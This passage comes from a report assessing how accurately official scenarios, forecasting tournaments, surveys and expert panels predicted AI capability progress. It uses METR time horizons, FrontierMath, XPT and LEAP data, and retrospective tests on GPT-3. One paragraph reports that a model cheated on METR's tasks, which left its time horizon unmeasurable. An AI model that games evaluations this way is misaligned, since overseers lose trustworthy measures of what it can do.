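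A single multiplier also assumes that progress is steady, and a capability jump breaks that assumption. A forecast based on the pace of progress on ARC-AGI-3 from March to early July 2026 would have badly underestimated the progress made in the next eight weeks.

### Official scenarios for 2030

Britain's Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the team grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. The team considered two possible outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. The team then scored capability in each scenario from 1 to 5.

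| Scenario | Capability | What AI can do by 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Struggles with complex reasoning; usually needs close supervision | Exceeded |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Produces text and video that people can hardly tell from human work | Largely reached |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Narrow systems automate many jobs, some through robots | General models have led instead |
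| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Open-source agents plan and carry out long tasks | Agents came early, but closed models lead |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | One system does almost any task, working for days or weeks | Partly reached |

The authors say that scenarios are never predictions, but a set like this does imply a range of plausible outcomes. The low end of that range, in which AI might still struggle with complex reasoning in 2030, was already doubtful when the government published the scenarios in April 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o3.

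GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, replaced the earlier set of scenarios and raised the lowest capability score, which now means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". The new scenarios follow three paths, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

No single path describes AI in late 2026. On the slow path, AI still has trouble producing new insights in 2030, and only the middle path includes mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts. Models were already solving open mathematical problems by autumn 2026, which put them well beyond the slow path in that field. They were not well beyond it in open-ended research, since reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues.

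The middle path is supposed to continue current trends, but it looks slow compared with the figures GO-Science quotes. According to METR, the length of software task that models complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Even if it doubled only every seven months, a rate the office also cites, it would pass a working month of about 167 hours in spring 2028. On the middle path, AI does tasks of "a month or longer" by 2030. The office warns against extrapolating from one benchmark, and a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. But readers would be misled if they took "continued progress" to mean that this trend would continue.

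The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) covers an even wider range of plausible scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that the OECD gives these scenarios no probabilities and calls its projections illustrative. Because they include every possible direction, they give no warning. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 and in hacking since February rule out a stall that began when the paper appeared, but progress could still stall in 2028.

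Such sets of scenarios can still help officials find weak points in a plan, which is their stated purpose. But in practice, users have to narrow the range. When Britain's health department adapted the new scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. That was a judgement about probability, and the scenario writers had deliberately left such judgements out.

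### Skill, luck and extrapolation

Kokotajlo's record looks better than that of any official set of scenarios, but people remember "What 2026 Looks Like" largely because it came true. Suppose that 500 people had each written a storyline in 2021 with five bold claims, and that each claim had a one-in-three chance of coming true by luck. Each author would have had only a 1 in 243 chance of getting all five right. But there would have been an 87% chance that at least one of the 500 did, and people would now remember that author's storyline.

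"AI 2027" is better evidence because its lead author was already known for forecasting when it appeared, so nobody picked it out afterwards for being right. "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, also attracted wide attention before anyone could check it. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. These results make pure luck an unlikely explanation, but the scenarios are not independent tests, because they relied on many of the same trends and would all have failed if those trends had stopped.

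Nardo thinks the trends explain most of the success. Forecasters did well by "taking log-linear graphs seriously", which means extending a line that shows steady exponential growth even when the result sounds like science fiction. That is probably the whole explanation for training compute and revenue, where anyone could have made similar forecasts by extending the trends. But no graph in 2021 tracked chatbots or agents. To predict those, Kokotajlo had to ask what people would build with a much better text predictor, and what it would still need. Writing a storyline forces an author to answer these questions, which a scaling law does not address.

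Workshops that combine uncertainties tend to skip both steps. The British team in 2023 had data on model growth and discussed scaling laws, but it reduced capability to two extremes so that it could combine them with politics, safety and other uncertainties. This gave its scenarios more breadth in the areas where Kokotajlo did worst, but less detail on capability, where he did best.

That trade may suit the coming years better than it suited 2021. Nardo notes that "AI 2027" is less precise than the weekend post, although a team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead instead of five. Nardo attributes this to governments, voters and the economy, which now have much more influence over how AI develops and don't follow straight-line trends.

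## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Storylines like Kokotajlo's come from one author or a small team, and people mostly remember the successful ones. In a forecasting tournament or survey, many people answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome, so the organisers can score everyone, including those who did badly. In several such exercises about AI since 2021, most participants expected it to improve more slowly than it did, though they overestimated its progress on a few questions.

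### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The term originally meant the most accurate two per cent of participants in an earlier tournament, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

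The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked through them in four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

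| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

The experts did better, but on average they still gave what happened only a one-in-four chance. All four results depended on better language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be.

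The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. One reason is that a few AI questions have little effect on an average over 38. Under the Brier score, where 2 is the worst possible result, the superforecasters' 2.3% on the Olympiad question scores 1.91 and the experts' 8.6% scores 1.67. Spread over 38 questions, that difference of 0.24 comes to about 0.006 per question.

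Many of the other questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Individual participants did no better on the 38 questions than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Expecting little to change is sensible in geopolitics, and the habit probably reduced the superforecasters' accuracy only a little in most of the tournament but a lot on AI.

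The superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

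Part of the forecasters' error on AI was that they underestimated spending. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to be $35 million in 2024 and to grow by 6% to 11% a year after that. The experts expected growth of 6% to 20%, while the research group Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Some participants argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that large companies were cutting costs. A year earlier, Kokotajlo had correctly expected training runs of more than $100 million by 2023. Spending is one of the more visible causes of progress, so forecasters who underestimated it were likely to underestimate benchmark scores too.

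The tournament's participants could have learned from an earlier contest. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that progress was faster than forecast in both that contest and a follow-up for 2023, and that experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did. The tournament's result on AI was the reverse, so a government can't assume that either group will forecast more accurately.

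### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the coming year. The 421 people who answered were unusual in that nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027".

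| Question | When the survey began, or soon after | Median forecast | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
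| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts are impressive for a volunteer survey. The median participant correctly expected the best model's RE-Bench score to rise from well below the human baseline to slightly above it within a year.

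The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck. OpenAI previewed o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Participants had not foreseen this jump. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the news and about 10% above it afterward. The 24% figure was OpenAI's own, but o3's highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%.

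Of the benchmarks, Cybench had the largest forecast error. Some participants did not extend the existing trend because they thought the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. This second group was forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do, and a reader who saw only the median forecast could not have separated the two.

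Survey participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and OpenAI made both changes. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median estimate for a rise from medium to high was 30%, but OpenAI made that change too.

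Under OpenAI's rules, a model could reach the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many participants focused on the first route and doubted that models could invent anything truly new. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but wrong about the help novices would get.

One event with a 30% chance proves little by happening. If the three ratings were independent, the chance of all three rising would have been

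0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65 = 12%

so the results suggest that participants underestimated these risks, without establishing it.

The survey gave participants an outdated revenue baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The true total by December was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion even from the correct baseline. Revenue actually grew 4.8 times, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

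Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so participants judged their own uncertainty fairly well. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results no better or worse than people who expected such machines later. The tournament's organisers likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. A person's accurate forecasts for next year are therefore weak evidence that they are right about 2040.

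### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that tracks what experts and the public believe about AI's abilities, use and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel has more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared some of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and the comparison includes his own answers.

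| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%; most people lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%; the average well below | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most about 3 hours; Todd 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
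| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The panel's averages hide much disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. A minister who read only the median would have missed the forecasters who were closest to being right, though nobody could have known for certain in advance who they were.

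Scoring forecasts for December 2026 before the year ends makes them look more conservative than they may prove to be, because a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong by July, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the year ends. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, for example, may turn out too high. But the forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low by such large margins that later results can't make them correct.

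A later round shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel estimated the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by December. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best measurement when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. This was roughly the doubling that the panel had predicted by the end of the year.

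### A time-horizon forecast for 2026

Time horizons have become a popular subject for forecasts because they put many kinds of software task on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff calculate them. They first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

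P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the time horizon at 50% success, and k a measure of how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one in two. If k is 1, the chance rises to 80% on tasks a quarter as long. This is why the LEAP figures, which require 80% success, are so much lower than the better-known 50% figures.

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model then measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so reaching her median would take 2.3 doublings. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which meant 1.3 of those doublings had happened in the first few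 weeks.

Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that by then they would succeed half the time at tasks more than 100 hours long.

Nobody can say exactly how wrong the January forecast was, because the test has too few long tasks to measure recent models precisely. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

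OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because it cheated on some of the tasks. In June METR calculated a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. Depending on the scoring rule, the horizon was either still some way short of Cotra's median forecast or far above it.

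METR had already enlarged the test once, in January, when its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

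The November update includes far longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some abilities but that models were weaker where judgement mattered. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An accurate forecast of the time horizon on tasks a computer can mark may therefore be a poor guide to how soon AI can do open-ended research.

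*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, including failed attempts. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 24 hours could really be anywhere from 10 to 55 hours. Forecasting how fast the horizon grows is therefore safer than forecasting when it will pass a given length.

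Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 26 AI systems to test whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount, and found that it does not. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but beyond that difficulty rises steadily. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating the whole curve treats some of the early growth as equal to later growth, even though it was easier to achieve.

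### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. The first was often setting his forecasts halfway between the old trend and a faster one that seemed to have begun in 2024. When he made these forecasts in early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, but it did.

Cotra did much the same. A 5-hour horizon would reach about 16 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, METR's older estimate, and 40 hours if it doubled every four months. Her median forecast of 24 hours lies between the two, and the faster trend gives the top of her range. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year but forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's results showed no slowdown by November 2026, though one could still come in 2027.

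Hedging in this way is reasonable with only a year of new data, because sudden accelerations in most statistics usually fade, which is also why the tournament's simple rules did well. The mistake is easier to see in the ranges than in the medians. A forecaster who thinks the faster trend has an even chance of continuing should put about half of the probability near the figure it leads to, but Cotra gave only 20% to anything above that figure.

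Todd's second mistake was underestimating gains at low scores. He used to read a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, but he now treats it as equal to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) multiply by a constant factor in each period. The table starts from a score of 2% and compares odds that double every three months with a straight line through the first two scores.

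| Months | Odds double every 3 months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 25% | 10% |
| 24 | 84% | 17% |

The two forecasters' predictions are identical after three months, but after two years one is 67 points too low. Much of what looks like a jump on such a benchmark is steady growth in the odds, which a forecaster can extrapolate.

Results on FrontierMath suggest that this correction would not have been enough. In Epoch AI's own tests, the best score rose from 18.7% to 40.7% during 2025, which roughly tripled the odds of a right answer. Had that growth continued, the score would have reached about 67% by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September, a more than twentyfold increase in the odds. However, Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

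Late information adds to both errors. The AI Digest survey quoted revenue from August, and the LEAP panel started from a time horizon that was out of date within three weeks. METR doesn't test every model, and it says one evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. When horizons double every four months, a forecaster whose latest figure is two months old starts about 30% too low.

### Forecasts that were too fast

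Some forecasters have overestimated progress. The clearest case in the AI Digest survey is SWE-bench Verified, where the median participant expected a best score of 88% and the actual best was 80.9%. Many reasoned that companies were training hard for this test and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Both arguments were sensible, and Epoch AI was puzzled that they failed. The models it had run on the test had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model could have come close to the forecast by solving only problems that at least one model had already solved.

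Participants also expected public concern about technology to reach 2%, more than three times the actual figure. A few predicted over 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would alarm people. Nardo found the same weakness in Kokotajlo's claims about politics and culture. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, as companies greatly expanded training by trial and error. One sign would have been a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than in the past, with no very large jumps. The case for very fast progress was a mild false alarm, because he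 had treated it as plausible without predicting it. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months after GPT-5's release.

Public figures have been bolder. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it had settled five of them. Only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

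- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The Ledger chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are more likely than ordinary ones to be extreme, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. It is also strict about dates, and counts an event that comes a year late as a failure. Todd looks at how late an event was, and would treat the same event as a near miss. By that measure, company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because things they promised in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Todd's measure is more useful to a government deciding whether to prepare at all, while the Ledger's is more useful for choosing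 when to spend the money.

"AI 2027" also erred, as Lifland and Kokotajlo found the world moving more slowly than their scenario. Its errors were still smaller than those of most surveys that underestimated progress.

### Limits set by the choice of questions

Forecasts are much easier to judge than horizon scans. A forecast that gives a number, a date and a probability meets the hardest level of foresight, and simple arithmetic can show how good it was. On benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 70% to 87% of the time. In a horizon scan for invasive species, experts rated 46 species "very likely" to reach Britain, and fewer than half arrived. Nobody can calculate such a figure for the bioengineering scans because their panels gave no probabilities.

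But the survey organisers chose which abilities these forecasters considered, whereas members of a horizon-scanning panel propose their own topics. About half of the AI Digest questions concerned skills used in AI research, because the survey was meant to track a world like that of "AI 2027", in which AI automates such research. Organisers with other concerns would have asked different questions. And no organiser could have asked for a forecast of ARC-AGI-3 scores before the ARC Prize Foundation designed the test.

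A survey can have an excellent score and still miss the most important development of the year. Its organisers publish the errors on the questions they asked, but nobody lists the questions they left out. Horizon scans have the same gap. Outsiders could check either one by listing the main capability jumps of the following two years and counting how many it had covered.

A well-chosen forecasting question can be useful even when the forecasts are wrong. By the end of 2025, about four months before Anthropic announced the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, Cybench scores were 20 points above the median forecast. Comparing the two would have shown that AI hacking ability was improving faster than well-informed people expected. The organisers had recorded the forecasts in advance, so the comparison did not depend on people's memories of what they had expected.

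Questions can also become hard or impossible to score after people have answered them. The AI Digest survey included a question about OpenAI's rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 and the organisers had to leave the question unscored. The time horizon posed a similar problem because the models passed the point where METR could measure them reliably. Organisers can guard against this by stating in advance what happens if a test is withdrawn or a model cheats or reaches the maximum score.

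Forecasts can also be misread because of how a question is worded. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* concerns a figure that LEAP's report presented as the probability experts gave to "rapid" AI progress. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but that 30% of the panel will call it rapid, would answer 30%. Someone who sees a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid would also answer 30%, so the answer doesn't show which of these very different beliefs a person holds.

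AI systems may soon make forecasts much cheaper to produce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now do about as well as superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. One of them, Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. An agency could use such a system to update thousands of forecasts every day, including many about abilities that seem unlikely to emerge. Somebody would still have to decide which abilities to ask about and specify a test to settle each question.

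## Whether the methods would have caught GPT-3 and AI mathematics

Two capability jumps offer a test of whether the methods of science policy would have led people to ask the right questions in time. In May 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples. In September 2026 AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A fair test should use only what people could have known by the end of 2019 for GPT-3 and by the end of 2024 for mathematics.

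### What GPT-3 could do

Before GPT-3, an engineer who wanted a language model to sort customer complaints by subject usually collected thousands of labelled complaints and trained the model further on them. With GPT-3, a user could type a few labelled complaints into the prompt, add a new one, and have the model label it by continuing the pattern, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this few-shot learning. It meant that one model could do many jobs that had each needed a separate project.

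OpenAI also found that larger models gained more from the examples. People who worked with small models had therefore seen little ability to learn from examples, just as they had seen little skill at addition.

### The signals at the end of 2019

The best clue was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned only to predict text, yet it could answer some questions about a passage. OpenAI's researchers also put pairs of English and French sentences in the prompt to see if it would translate the next one. This was few-shot learning, though they didn't call it that. The results were poor. From French to English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations, while the best system that had learned without translated sentences scored 33.5.

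There were signs that a larger model would do better. GPT-2's results improved across the four sizes that OpenAI tested and had not levelled off. In 2017 researchers at Baidu had shown, for translation, speech recognition and other tasks, that prediction error falls smoothly as training data grows. OpenAI's scaling laws for language models came out in January 2020, just too late for this test. OpenAI had also estimated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company.

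Anyone could have made a rough forecast of GPT-3's size. OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, had 117 million parameters, so GPT-2 was 13 times as large after eight months. Two more steps of the same size give

1.5 billion × 13 × 13 ≈ 250 billion

parameters by June 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion. A trend drawn through two points is fragile, and the largest language model that anyone had published by the end of 2019 had only 11 billion. But a panel that took the trend seriously would have had good reason to ask what a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 could do.

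### Three American reports

None of the three main American exercises of the period included that question, understandably, since all three came out before GPT-2. They still show what experts expected of AI in general.

For *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term project at Stanford University, asked 17 experts to describe AI's likely effects on a typical North American city. They found no "general purpose" AI and wrote of the existing systems, "Each application typically requires years of specialized research and careful, unique construction." That was accurate in 2016, but they based their outlook for the next 14 years on it, and GPT-3 overturned it in less than four. They did identify the topic, noting that language research was moving towards systems that could hold a conversation.

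In October 2016 the White House published a report on preparing for AI. The report agreed with the experts consulted for it that general AI was at least decades away, but it also listed milestones that the government should watch for on the way. One was a single system that could handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks. Another was progress in transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to others. Together these come close to describing GPT-3, although the report's example of the first was a robot that cleans houses, and it gave no dates for either.

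The US Government Accountability Office, which assesses technology for Congress, published a study of AI in March 2018 after holding an expert forum. The study covered cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. The experts talked of a coming "third wave" of AI that would adapt to its context, but this was too general to count as a warning about language models. Assessors who divide AI by economic sector are likely to miss an advance that belongs to no sector, because nobody is assigned to look for it.

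### Japan's survey of 2019

Japan has run the closest thing to a full test. Its National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. According to NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), the eleventh round combined a horizon scan, a workshop, a Delphi survey and scenarios. About 100 people met in January 2018 and proposed 50 images of Japanese society in 2040. Separately, 74 experts drew up 702 technical topics, and thousands of researchers then estimated when each would become reality.

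OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, six days before the first Delphi round opened, and the second round ran until mid-June. The timing was almost ideal for respondents to take the model into account, but the people who wrote the topics could not have done so.

The table gives some results from NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), a preliminary report on the survey. Importance runs from −2 to +2. The first date is the median estimate of when the technology would work somewhere in the world, and the second is the estimate of when people in Japan could use it.

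| Topic | Importance | Works somewhere | In use in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting wanted information from free text and conversation | 1.28 | 2026 | 2029 |
| Writing, debugging and testing programs automatically | 1.12 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Conversation that feels natural to people | 0.98 | 2028 | 2030 |
| AI secretary that arranges meetings and drafts reports | 0.92 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Machine-learning tools that beginners can use | 0.77 | 2024 | 2025 |
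| Generating text, images and sound that seem natural | 0.74 | 2027 | 2029 |

The experts chose their topics well, and someone who read the list in 2019 would have had a good outline of what chatbots later did, but the dates were much too late. In a 2020 OpenAI test, people judging whether short news articles came from GPT-3 or a person were right 52% of the time, barely above chance. Natural-seeming images and sound took a few years longer, so everything the topic covered arrived perhaps three to five years before the median date of 2027. ChatGPT brought natural conversation to Japanese users in November 2022, about seven years earlier than forecast.

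The dates were also less informative than they seem. Respondents chose from periods of about five years, and 2026–2030 was the most common choice for 84 of the 107 topics in computing and services. A planner can't use that answer to decide which of the 84 to prepare for first.

None of the 11 topics on data science and AI mentions learning a new task from a few examples. The closest topic is machine-learning tools for beginners, which respondents expected sooner than almost anything else. They probably imagined simpler software for training models, but beginners got a model that they could instruct in ordinary language.

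Asking experts the same questions again may have made their predicted dates less accurate. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that in the previous survey the second round made the expected date two or three years later for about 20% of topics. Such caution had usually been justified. 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of the early surveys, reports that about 70% of the topics from the first five had come at least partly true. But only 10% of those in the fifth survey had come fully true after 20 years, compared with 28% for the first. Experts who knew this record had good reason to add a few years to an exciting forecast, but for language models, adding years made the error larger.

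### Grading the four exercises

| Exercise | Topic | Specific ability | Date with a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford panel, 2016 | Yes, conversation | No; assumed the opposite | No |
| White House, 2016 | Yes, more general systems | Partly | No |
| Government Accountability Office, 2018 | Only vaguely | No | No |
| Japan's Delphi survey, 2019 | Yes | Natural text, but not few-shot learning | Dates without probabilities, and years too late |

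The White House group did surprisingly well without any data on language models. It asked which changes would show that AI was becoming more general, a question better suited to finding jumps than the one the other American groups mostly asked, which was where the AI of the day would spread. Its milestones were broad, though. An official watching for a housecleaning robot, for example, would have had no reason to read a paper about predicting text.

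### What each method would have produced in 2019

A horizon scan at the end of 2019 would almost certainly have included machine-written text. OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse, and the press had covered the decision widely. Because the concern was misuse, the entry would probably have been about fake news and spam. The scan would have identified few-shot learning only if a panel member had read the translation experiment in the GPT-2 paper and persuaded the others that a score of 11.5 was the most important number in the paper. A panel from many fields would probably have voted against that argument.

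Panels also need time to use what they find. NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 科学技術や社会のトレンド把握*, a review of the Japanese scan, acknowledges that the later stages used only part of the material, partly because there was too little time to discuss it.

A technology assessment had the best chance of foreseeing GPT-3. Assessors could have worked out the likely size of the next model, interviewed people at OpenAI and asked what the company would do with Microsoft's money. Even without inside information, they could have reasoned that a much larger model would get better at tasks GPT-2 did badly, such as translating from examples. That prediction would have reached the middle level of foresight. But a parliament would first have had to request a study of language models, and in 2019 few politicians had heard of them.

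A scenario workshop would probably have done worst. Participants usually start from the society they want or fear and work back to the technology. NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査におけるバックキャストとフォーキャストの比較分析* compared this approach with working forwards from current research and found that working backwards identified few basic technologies whose uses are hard to picture. A program that predicts the next word was such a technology. A workshop would more likely have described a world full of convincing propaganda, which people already worried about because of GPT-2.

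### The signals on mathematics at the end of 2024

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2024 mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026 AI solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd.

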